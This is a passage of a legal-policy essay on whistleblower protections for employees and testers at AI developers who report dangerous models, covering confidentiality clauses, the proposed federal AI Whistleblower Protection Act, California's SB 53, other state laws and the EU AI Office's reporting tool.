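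The government may have more leverage over developers than that list suggests. In August 2026, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the framework as, in effect, a licensing system. If developers won't release a model without the government's approval, a warning to the right official could delay a release even if no statute forbids it.

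A tester might still hesitate to write to the center because it is unclear who would see the report. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) says that the center had no permanent leader in November, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political pressure will mute its findings, while others think closeness to the president could give it more influence. The SEC's whistleblower program at least has rules on confidentiality.

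### Recipient and subject matter

KBR's phrase "any governmental agency or entity" clearly covers the center, as does "any federal agency" in the invented clause. But both exceptions apply only to possible violations of federal law. LawAI's tester has evidence about biological weapons, which is the kind of information the center looks for. A clause with KBR's exception still forbids the tester to send it unless releasing the model breaks a federal law.

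Trafigura's wording does not require a violation, but NIST's list of voluntary tasks would help a company argue that the center is not a "regulatory or law enforcement agency". IDEX's wording does not require a violation either, and it avoids that dispute about the center's status. Whether the tester may write to the center can therefore depend on which settlement the employer's lawyers copied.

The answer changes if the company has lied to the center. A federal criminal statute forbids knowingly making a materially false statement to the executive branch, and it can apply to information a company volunteers. A tester who knows the company gave the center false test results can therefore report a possible violation of federal law and explain the danger as part of that report. This route, like the one through securities law, depends on what the company has said.

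A drafter could fix the subject-matter limit by extending the exception to cover a possible violation of law "or a substantial danger to public health, public safety or national security". The SEC would have no reason to object, because the addition would not restrict reports to its staff.

### Why a list of named bodies goes out of date

NIST (2025) recorded the center's first name change in June 2025. The second presumably followed from an order President Trump issued in September 2026. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in documents other than statutes. A bill that a House committee approved in June 2026 would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center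 measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Suppose a contract from 2024 permits reports to "the US AI Safety Institute". A judge would probably treat today's center as the same body, but an employee may not know that the institute was renamed. A company could also argue that the exception covered an office with a safety mission, not one that promotes standards and innovation. That argument would become stronger if Congress moved the testing work to another department.

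Naming agencies as examples still helps employees. If an exception covers "any federal agency, including the Department of Commerce," a tester can see that it includes the center, even if the center is renamed again. CBRE's phrase "comparable" agency is riskier because the parties could dispute whether a testing office is comparable to the SEC.

### Federal protections that already exist

Federal law gives some protection to people who report to the government, whatever their contracts permit. Three existing rules are relevant to AI developers, and each covers only reports on certain subjects to certain recipients.

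| Rule | What the report must concern | Who may receive it | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immunity under the Defend Trade Secrets Act | A suspected violation of law | A federal, state or local official, or a lawyer, in confidence | Removes liability under trade secret law |
| Contractor statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Serious misuse of a federal contract or federal money, a violation of law related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Congress, inspectors general, officials who manage the contract, law enforcement, and certain others | Forbids reprisals |
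| Procurement rule on confidentiality agreements | Waste, fraud or abuse related to the performance of a government contract | A federal agency's authorized investigators or law enforcement officials | Forbids contract terms that restrict the report |

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets, but gives whistleblowers immunity from such suits. To qualify, a disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", as quoted by LawAI. An engineer who gives a lawyer details of a model's design to show that the company broke export controls should be immune. The immunity does not cover an engineer who sends the same details to the center because the model is dangerous but lawful. It also does not cover reports to foreign authorities, and the disclosure must be made "in confidence", so the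 engineer cannot copy in a journalist.

The Act requires employers to include a notice of this immunity in any agreement about confidential information that an employee, contractor or consultant has signed since the Act took effect, though a reference to a company policy is enough. An employer that leaves out the notice can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that person under the Act. Confidentiality agreements therefore usually have a paragraph near the end that looks like a whistleblower exception, and employees may have read it without realizing how narrow the immunity is.

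The trade secret immunity notice is a poor substitute for a whistleblower exception. The immunity covers liability under trade secret law and doesn't mention breach of contract claims. An internal email showing that managers skipped a test may contain no trade secret, in which case the immunity would not apply but the confidentiality clause still would. A court might refuse to enforce the clause against a report of a crime, but the notice does not guarantee that.

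The contractor statute is more useful to someone with a safety concern, because it covers a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out that the statute protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees. A developer that sells its models to a federal agency is a contractor, but a voluntary testing agreement with the center probably doesn't make it one, since the government isn't buying anything.

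Suppose LawAI's tester works for a developer that sells the Department of Agriculture a chatbot built on the dangerous model. The statute covers reports of a violation of law only if the violation relates to a federal contract, but it does not explicitly set that limit for reports of danger. The tester could argue that any substantial and specific danger counts. A court might still want some connection to the contract, given the statute's purpose. Here the connection is that the government is using the same model.

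The tester's protection also depends on who receives the report. The statute protects a report to a member of Congress or to the Commerce Department's inspector general. It protects a report to the center only if the recipient has one of the listed roles, such as managing the contract. A scientist who evaluates models normally doesn't have such a role. Someone who wants the center to have the information could send it to the inspector general and ask that office to pass it on.

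Employees can't waive these rights in a contract. But the statute has exceptions for intelligence work, and a separate statute covers contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. The rules therefore depend on which customer the work is for, and an employee may not know that.

The procurement rule works more like Rule 21F-17(a), because it applies to the wording of a contract before anyone retaliates. Contractors may not make employees or subcontractors sign confidentiality agreements that restrict lawful reports of waste, fraud or abuse to the proper investigators, and they must tell staff that older restrictions of this kind no longer apply. But a company can use a dangerous model to perform its government contract without any waste, fraud or abuse. In that case, the contractor statute would protect the tester from dismissal for reporting the danger, but the procurement rule would still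 allow a clause that appears to forbid the report.

### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect private-sector employees whether or not their employer has a government contract. Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it as S. 1792 in May 2025, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored the House version, H.R. 3460. The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors.

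The U.S. Senate's proposed *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports on two subjects, one of which is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse in security that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art AI system, by theft or otherwise. An engineer who finds that the company stores its model weights on a poorly protected server could report this without identifying a law that the company is breaking.

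An "AI violation" is either a violation of federal law connected with AI or a failure to "appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI's tester should qualify under the second part. The tester needs only to reasonably believe that the danger exists, so an honest mistake would not remove the protection. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) expect that reports of highly speculative harms would remain unprotected, because the danger must be specific.

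The bill's list of recipients is narrower than its subject matter. Outside the company, it protects reports to "the appropriate regulatory official", the US Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, and any member or committee of Congress. As under Trafigura's wording, it is therefore doubtful whether reports to the center are protected. A judge might read "regulatory" broadly enough to include the center, because it would be odd for a federal law on AI whistleblowers to omit the federal office that tests AI models. Congress could prevent the dispute by writing "any federal agency" or by expressly authorizing the center to receive reports. California's SB 53 already uses a broader phrase, "a federal authority".

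The bill also protects internal reports to a supervisor or someone with authority to deal with the problem. That would help employees like the two at OpenAI who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring.

Under the proposed act, a dismissed employee would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court for a jury trial. An employee who won would get reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. The bill offers no award for a successful tip.

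The bill gives employees several years to sue in court, but they must first complain to the Department of Labor. The deadline for that complaint may be only 90 days, because the bill applies the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law with that deadline. Unless Congress clarifies this, an employee who waited a year, relying on the longer period, could find the claim barred.

Contracts could not waive or alter the bill's "rights and remedies", and an employer could not force a claim into arbitration first. A confidentiality clause therefore couldn't remove the protection from retaliation. But the bill doesn't require anyone to rewrite the clause, so a tester whose contract forbids the report would still have to know that a federal statute overrides it.

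### The bill's progress

The Senate referred the bill to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee (U.S. Senate, 2025). In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions.

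All of these were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026. If S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, they will expire and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### The amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, support the bill but want many changes. The most important one for confidentiality clauses would copy the SEC's approach and bar employers from impeding or discouraging a protected report, including by "imposing, maintaining, enforcing, or threatening to enforce" an agreement that someone could reasonably understand to forbid such a report.

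Because that wording expressly covers maintaining an agreement, it would avoid Commissioner Mersinger's objection to the Trafigura order. The test would also depend on how an employee could reasonably understand the clause, so general savings wording would be risky for employers. Sayidali and colleagues support the change by citing a March 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog. It found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage employees from reporting even when the agreements are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable.

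The proposal is less clear about who would enforce the ban on restrictive contracts. Rule 21F-17(a) has had an effect because the SEC can bring a case without waiting for a victim. The proposed fine, imposed by the Secretary of Labor, would apply to violations of the bill's ban on retaliation. For the secretary to enforce the ban on restrictive contracts too, Congress would have to put it in the same subsection or give the secretary separate authority over it. Otherwise, an employee deterred by a contract might have a right that no agency enforces.

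Gitau and colleagues also want to delete the words about a failure to "appropriately respond". A hypothetical from Bullock and Arnold shows why. A company finds that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to bypass, and releases the model. The company could say it responded and the employee who went to the government was merely dissatisfied with the response. The employee would then have to argue about how good the safeguards were as well as how dangerous the model was.

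Gitau and colleagues call this a double burden of proof, which overstates the problem a little, since the employee needs only a reasonable belief on both points. The words cause a more serious problem with timing. A tester who finds a danger on Monday and wants to report it before a Friday release may not yet be able to identify a failure. Without the words, reporting the danger would be enough for protection. Employers could fairly object that this would also protect staff who report dangers the company is already handling well, but such a report does the company little harm if it is confidential.

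Another amendment would protect people who have access to a non-public model under a written agreement. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it may not protect a METR researcher from a developer that METR tests models for. The amendment would cover the researcher and let some people with this kind of access go directly to court. It would need a matching change to the definition of an employer, because the developer can't dismiss the researcher but can cut off access to the model.

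The other proposals mainly concern retaliation:

| Issue | The bill now | Proposed change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State law | Protects reports of federal violations only | Add violations of state AI laws, and state regulators and attorneys general as recipients |
| Helping and refusing | Protects people who assist official investigations | Also protect people who help a colleague report or refuse an order they reasonably believe is unlawful |
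| Equity | Doubles lost pay without mentioning shares | Count equity as pay |
| Proof of retaliation | The employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal | Presume retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days |
| Visas | Doesn't mention immigration status | Treat withdrawing visa sponsorship in response to a report as retaliation |
| Penalties | The employer pays only the employee's remedies | Fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue per violation, and possible prison terms for individuals |
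| Waiting for a decision | Relief comes after the employee wins | Allow a temporary order while the case continues |

The equity proposal may matter most to senior staff. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. For someone on that pay, doubling only the salary might just replace the lost shares, and a court might consider the value of unvested shares too speculative to count.

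The proposed fines are much larger than the SEC's. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $500 million for one act of retaliation, while Foot Locker paid the SEC $148,000 for all its award waivers. A maximum that large would deter companies, but it would also give them a reason to oppose the bill, which has met little resistance so far.

### The trade-secret and security objection

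Supporters of whistleblower laws have made many of the arguments about trade secrets. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, raised different concerns about the bill in June 2025. It warned of complaints based on "subjective concerns", such as whether safeguards were sufficient, and noted that the bill could cover every employer that uses AI tools, not just the companies that develop them. Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial opposition from industry at that stage.

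The bill's supporters answer the trade-secret objection by saying that the bill protects confidential reporting, not publication. It would not protect an employee who gave model weights to a competitor or a newspaper. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that the bill covers more people and more kinds of disclosure than California's law while still safeguarding employers' legitimate interests. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets they learn at work can also face criminal charges.

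This answers concerns about rivals well, but concerns about security less well. The bill protects reports to any member of Congress, and a congressional office may have no secure way to store a method for getting weapons instructions out of a model. Hackers could steal any copy of that method. LawAI suggested a government office or hotline that could handle such reports securely, but the bill creates no such office. LawAI also thought Congress could limit protection to reports made there if companies remained worried.

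If only one office were a protected recipient, and it had no permanent leader or its staff feared the White House, a serious warning might lead to no action and the employee would have no other protected way to report it. Congress could keep the list of recipients broad but require that weights, code and hazardous instructions go only through a secure channel. Most warnings don't need that material, because a tester can describe what the model helped with, give the test scores and explain what managers decided, and an agency can ask for more.

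One of the July amendments would make the objection harder to answer. It would protect public disclosure if earlier reports had failed, if reporting through the usual channels would be futile, or if the employee reasonably believed the danger was serious and imminent. This protection may be justified when officials ignore a warning, but the proposal excludes only classified information, so an employee might claim protection after publishing a dangerous technique that the government had never classified. Limiting protection to details the public needs to understand the danger would remove much of that risk.

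The bill also may not protect some reports that disclose trade secrets. It protects only a "lawful act" of reporting, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity only to reports of suspected violations of law. If a tester gives trade secrets to an agency to explain a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that the disclosure was itself unlawful and therefore unprotected. A court might well reject that argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but the tester could not be sure of this when making the report. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to every confidential report that the bill protects, but the July proposals do not include this change.

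## Reports to state attorneys general under California's SB 53 and other state laws

Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but California already protects some employees who warn the attorney general about dangerous AI. Many confidentiality-clause exceptions modeled on SEC settlements do not cover these warnings, because they allow reports only to federal agencies or only about violations of federal law. A developer that publishes false claims about its safety tests may have broken only a state law, and LawAI's tester may have found no violation. In both cases, the employee needs a state law that overrides the contract.

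### The ban on contracts that prevent a report

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and added sections 1107 and 1107.1 to the California Labor Code. These sections apply to frontier developers, which SB 53 defines as those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. The number has very probably grown since.

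Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, bars a developer from making, adopting, enforcing or entering into any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents a covered employee from disclosing certain dangers and violations to certain recipients. It also bars retaliation for those disclosures. An earlier draft, summarized in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), covered only rules, regulations and policies. A coalition that included the bill's sponsors told the committee that companies' agreements often limit "nearly all disclosures that are not explicitly protected by law". The final version also covers contracts.

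Rule 21F-17(a) forbids any action to "impede" a report, whereas section 1107.1 forbids terms that "prevent" one. A developer could therefore still argue that a clause no court would enforce does not prevent anyone from reporting. A judge should reject this argument, because any clause that breaks section 1107.1 is presumably unenforceable, and accepting the argument would leave the ban with no clauses to cover.

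SB 53 is harder to apply to old contracts. If a developer had a tester sign a confidentiality clause with no exceptions in 2023 and has not mentioned it since, the developer has not made, adopted or entered into anything since SB 53 took effect, and it may not be enforcing the clause either. Gitau and colleagues' proposed amendment to the federal bill would cover this case, because it also forbids employers to maintain such an agreement. SB 53 relies on notice instead. Developers must either post a notice of covered employees' rights at work and give new and remote staff an equivalent notice, or send covered employees a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it. A tester who reads the notice should realize that the 2023 clause cannot stop a protected report.

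Only the SEC can bring a case under Rule 21F-17(a), but section 1107.1 lets covered employees go to court themselves. They can ask for a temporary order by showing reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on their colleagues. Since a restrictive contract is itself a violation, a tester could apparently ask a judge to suspend the clause before reporting anything. Few people would sue, because a lawsuit identifies the tester to the company, as a prior-notice requirement does.

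Fines for violating SB 53's whistleblower protections are small, at most $10,000 per violation according to the Institute for Law & AI. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* warns employers about penalties of up to $1 million, but that figure appears to apply to the law's other duties, such as publishing safety reports.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

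A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. Section 1107, also on FindLaw, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
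- more than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it

The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

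These limits leave out some serious dangers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human does not count, however large it is. The March 2025 draft included all cyberattacks but set the threshold at more than 100 people. The final definition also leaves out a model whose bad medical advice kills 500 patients one at a time, because those deaths do not come from a single incident and the model is not doing any of the three listed things.

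Section 1107.1 requires an employee to have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a qualifying danger, so a tester who wrongly estimates 200 deaths can still be protected. The Institute considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that employees would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material, and that this departs from standard whistleblower law, but this overstates what they must prove.

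Luskin's point about deterrence is stronger, because an employee deciding whether to report has to guess how a judge would later view an estimate of deaths from something that has never happened. The danger must also be specific. A test result for a named model probably meets that requirement, but a general belief that advanced AI could kill everyone probably does not.

### A safety evaluator in San Francisco

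Suppose LawAI's tester works in San Francisco. Section 1107 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, certain thefts of model weights, a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The definition describes the employee's job, so it can be met even if no incident has happened. Someone who tests whether models can help with biological weapons should easily meet it.

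The tester's results show that the model gives extremely effective help, which is good evidence of expert-level assistance. A successful attack could clearly kill more than 50 people. The company's best reply would be that the model only repeats published papers, so the tester should explain what the model added, such as corrections to mistakes that a reader of those papers would make.

If the tester has reasonable cause to believe all this, section 1107.1 protects a report to the attorney general even though the release breaks no law. The invented clause's wording still forbids the report, but the developer may not enforce it. The tester could also write to the Commerce Department's center, which is "a federal authority".

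A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made a report. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but section 1107.1 protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for that belief. An employee whose honest suspicion had little basis could therefore use the channel properly, be identified and dismissed, and have no claim under that section. The Institute thinks companies could often work out who made an anonymous report.

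The attorney general may not be able to do much with the warning. According to the Institute, the office has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the office has announced it is hiring an AI expert. They also cite an AIWI survey in which every frontier lab employee who responded had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

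The Institute also criticizes the external channels for having no confidentiality requirements, but this overstates the problem with the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which covered employees can use under section 1107.1. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explains that officials must keep the caller's identity and employer confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, according to the text on CounselStack, so a competitor or journalist cannot obtain them with a records request.

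### An engineer outside the safety team

Suppose an engineer who maintains the same company's billing software learns of the test results from a colleague. It is uncertain exactly which employees the law covers. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. A billing engineer is not covered on either reading. The March 2025 draft would have protected all of a developer's employees, but late amendments narrowed eligibility, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

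The engineer can still use section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, but only to report a violation. SB 53 makes it easier to find one. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the framework promised a full biological-weapons test before release and the company skipped half of it, the company has broken California law. The engineer can report that to any "government or law enforcement agency" and include the test results as evidence. Other violations to look for include:

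- a materially false statement about catastrophic risk
- a missing transparency report
- failure to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury

The engineer could also send the report to the Office of Emergency Services. Oddly, section 1107.1 does not list that office as a recipient of the tester's warning about a lawful danger.

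Section 1102.5, as the committee summarizes it, bars an employer from having a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reports of violations, but the summary does not mention contracts. SB 53 forbids developers to enter into contracts that prevent disclosures protected by section 1102.5, but only for covered employees. A company could argue that, by limiting the ban to covered employees, the legislature chose not to ban such contracts for everyone else.

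The engineer would answer that a form every new employee must sign is a company policy, whatever it is called. That argument seems stronger, and a judge would be reluctant to award damages against someone for reporting a crime. Section 1102.5 also forbids the company from firing the engineer for a protected report, so the dispute is mainly about the clause.

If the engineer knows only about the danger, the safest course may be to tell a member of the safety team. A confidentiality clause normally forbids only disclosure outside the company. The safety employee can then report to the attorney general, because section 1107.1 does not require first-hand knowledge.

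### Who may receive a report and who may make one

Section 1107.1 lists four kinds of recipient: "the Attorney General", "a federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin objects that "the Attorney General" could mean California's or the United States'. Ganz and Koch read it as California's, and the text supports them because the section lets covered employees make these reports through the whistleblower hotline, which California's attorney general runs. The US Attorney General is a federal authority anyway, so an employee can probably report to either.

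Reports to Congress are less clearly protected than reports to a federal agency, so a cautious employee would write to an agency. Luskin and the Institute both question whether "a federal authority" includes a member of Congress. An ordinary reader might think it does, but "authority" can also mean an agency with power over the matter. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lists Congress separately from federal agencies, and California's legislature could have listed it too.

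Section 1107.1 lists no foreign body as a recipient, so it does not protect a covered employee who warns the EU AI Office or the UK AI Security Institute about a danger that breaks no law. Section 1102.5 refers to "a government or law enforcement agency" without specifying American ones. A lawyer could argue that this covers EU agencies, but relying on that argument would be risky for an employee. Neither section expressly protects publishing a warning, even when the danger is imminent.

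Contractors have a weaker claim to protection than staff. The Institute reads both sections as excluding them, although it thinks someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee. Ganz and Koch also think a good lawyer could make that argument. Greenberg Traurig advises developers to review their third-party contracts because California defines "employee" broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers of one worker.

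That argument would rarely help a researcher at an independent evaluator such as METR, who is employed by the evaluator rather than the developer. Ganz and Koch report that legislators removed protections for outside evaluators at the last minute. A developer can therefore still use a nondisclosure agreement to stop an evaluator from warning the state about its findings.

SB 53's protection of former employees is uncertain. Section 1107 describes a covered employee as someone who is responsible for certain risks, and a person who has left the company no longer is. However, a departing tester who signs a separation agreement before leaving is still a covered employee when signing. The more favorable reading is that the agreement was unlawful when the company made it and remains unlawful after the tester leaves. Otherwise SB 53 would not reach some of the agreements that caused the controversy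 at OpenAI. A tester who signs a week after leaving has a harder case.

### New York, Connecticut and Illinois

Other states differ from California in who may report, how large the danger must be and whether the law restricts contracts at all.

| Law | In force from | Who may report a danger that breaks no law | Minimum size of the danger | Restriction on contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
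| California, section 1107.1 | January 2026 | Covered employees | More than 50 people or $1 billion | No terms that prevent the report |
| New York, section 740 | January 2022, in its present form | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | None | None |
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | October 2026 | Covered employees | More than 50 people or $1 billion | No terms that allow punishment for the report |
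| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act with the Whistleblower Act | January 2027 | All employees | None | For covered employees, no terms that prevent the report |

New York's Labor Law section 740 would protect LawAI's tester from retaliation without requiring an estimate of deaths. Employees need only reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law or endangering public health and safety, according to Caffera's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021). The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* defines "employee" to include former employees and individual independent contractors. The billing engineer would qualify too. Congress has long been among the public bodies that can receive reports, and is listed in Justia's *Retaliatory personnel action by employers; prohibition* (2014).

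But section 740 bans retaliation and does not regulate contracts, so it doesn't directly help a New York tester whose contract prohibits disclosure without exception. A former employee sued for breach might argue that the suit was retaliation, because the 2021 amendment covers actions that would harm a former employee's current or future employment, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors* (2021). Section 740 also generally requires a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor before going to a public body, a kind of requirement that the SEC has penalized companies for putting in contracts. Notice isn't required when the danger is imminent and serious.

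New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, contains no whistleblower protections. Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* described protections in an earlier draft, including temporary court orders. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and later signed amendments that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). None of the ten sections in the replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is about employees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* confirms that the protections are absent.

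The RAISE Act will help staff indirectly by creating new violations that they can report under section 740. It also requires a state office to set up a channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident. Employees could use this channel, but the act does not release them from their confidentiality clauses.

Connecticut's rules took effect on October 1, 2026. Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* says they largely mirror California's, but they differ on contracts. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) forbids contracts providing that the developer may punish an employee for a report protected by the state's general whistleblower statute. It also forbids terms that let a supervisor, or a covered colleague with power to investigate, retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic danger.

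KBR's old form threatened dismissal, so Connecticut's ban would cover a similar form used by an AI developer. Without its exception, the invented clause would read "Employee shall not disclose Confidential Information to anyone outside the Company", and a developer could argue that the ban does not apply because the clause provides for no punishment. The act also does not specify who outside the company may receive a warning about a catastrophic danger. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) notes that the act's definition of catastrophic risk omits a model that evades control. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1,000 per violation.

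As written, the Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will provide the broadest protection. It copies most of California's section 1107.1 and adds Illinois's emergency management agency as a recipient of reports. Governor Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The act also forbids developers to use contracts to prevent covered employees from making disclosures protected by the Illinois Whistleblower Act. That statute already protects any employee who, in good faith, tells a government agency about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, so a developer in Chicago may not contractually bar a safety tester from reporting a danger that threatens ten people, even if it breaks no law. California has a parallel provision, but section 1102.5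 protects only reports of violations.

It is less clear who will enforce that ban. The Illinois act creates no private right to sue, and its civil penalties do not cover violations of the whistleblower section. An employee could probably raise the ban as a defense if the company sued for breach, but might have no way to challenge the clause before being sued.

### Place of work and choice of law

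Employment contracts usually name the state whose law governs them. The Institute for Law & AI writes that California's whistleblower law covers only employees whose contracts are under California law. But a company cannot always avoid a state's employment law by naming another state in the contract, and courts also look at where the person works.

Suppose the San Francisco tester's employment agreement says Delaware law governs it. Section 925 of California's Labor Code protects people who mainly live and work in California. They can void a term that their employer required as a condition of employment if it deprives them of California law's protection in a dispute arising there. The tester can then rely on section 1107.1. Section 925 has an exception for employees whose own lawyer negotiated the term, which could cover senior researchers who hired a lawyer to negotiate their pay. A company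 might also argue that a separation agreement is not a condition of employment. If section 925 did not apply, the tester would have to persuade the court that California's policy should prevail over the parties' choice of law.

The reverse case is less certain. If a tester works from home in Chicago under a contract that names California law, California courts may hesitate to apply the state's employment statutes to work done entirely elsewhere. The tester would do better to rely on Illinois law, which also protects more kinds of warning. A New York tester can use section 740 against retaliation, and could also argue that the choice of California law makes section 1107.1's ban on restrictive contracts apply.

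A developer's location does not reliably show which rule applies. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the RAISE Act covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no such limit. These provisions determine which developers must comply, but not which employees can sue. Connecticut's act covers developers "doing business in the state" and does not expressly require their employees to work there, though a court might well infer that requirement.

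Federal action could also remove some of these protections. The Forum describes a White House order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Ganz and Koch warn that a federal moratorium could take away insiders' ability to speak up. If SB 53 no longer applied, section 1102.5 would probably survive because it covers every industry, but the billing engineer would have fewer violations to report.

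Someone who works from home in a state with no comparable law may be protected only by the federal rules and the exception in the contract. In that case, a tester in San Francisco could lawfully warn the attorney general about a danger that breaks no law, but a colleague in the other state with the same job and contract would breach the contract by sending the same letter.

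## Reports to the EU AI Office

A tester in San Francisco who may warn California's attorney general has no clear right to warn the EU AI Office, although the Office has more power to act on the warning. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the EU's 2024 AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The act applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

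### The whistleblower tool

The office opened an online channel for insiders on November 24, 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can use the channel if they have a professional connection to a company that provides a general-purpose model, or to one whose AI systems the office supervises. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Former employees also qualify. Users don't have to live in the EU, and AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) says an employee in California could use the channel.

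The office invites reports of possible violations of the AI Act and of "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as AIWI quotes it. A tester can therefore submit a warning without identifying a violation, though the law may not protect the tester for doing so.

Whistleblowers can report to the EU AI Office anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them answer the office's questions without giving their names. AIWI reports that only three staff members receive the reports, and that the office needs a whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised the office on the channel's policies, so it isn't neutral. It also says it cannot verify how the policies work in practice. People with no professional connection to a company can use a separate complaints tool,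 but they must identify themselves (European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*).

According to Pingen, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen working days whether it can handle the case. It reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. A tester who sends a report on Monday about a model due for release that Friday may get no answer before the release.

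For its first eight months, the tool offered confidentiality but little legal protection. *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (Creatives Unite, 2025) quotes the Commission's warning that there was "no legal protection against retaliation" for people who broke a nondisclosure agreement by reporting a breach of the AI Act. Such reports gained protection on August 2, 2026, when the EU's Whistleblower Directive began to cover them.

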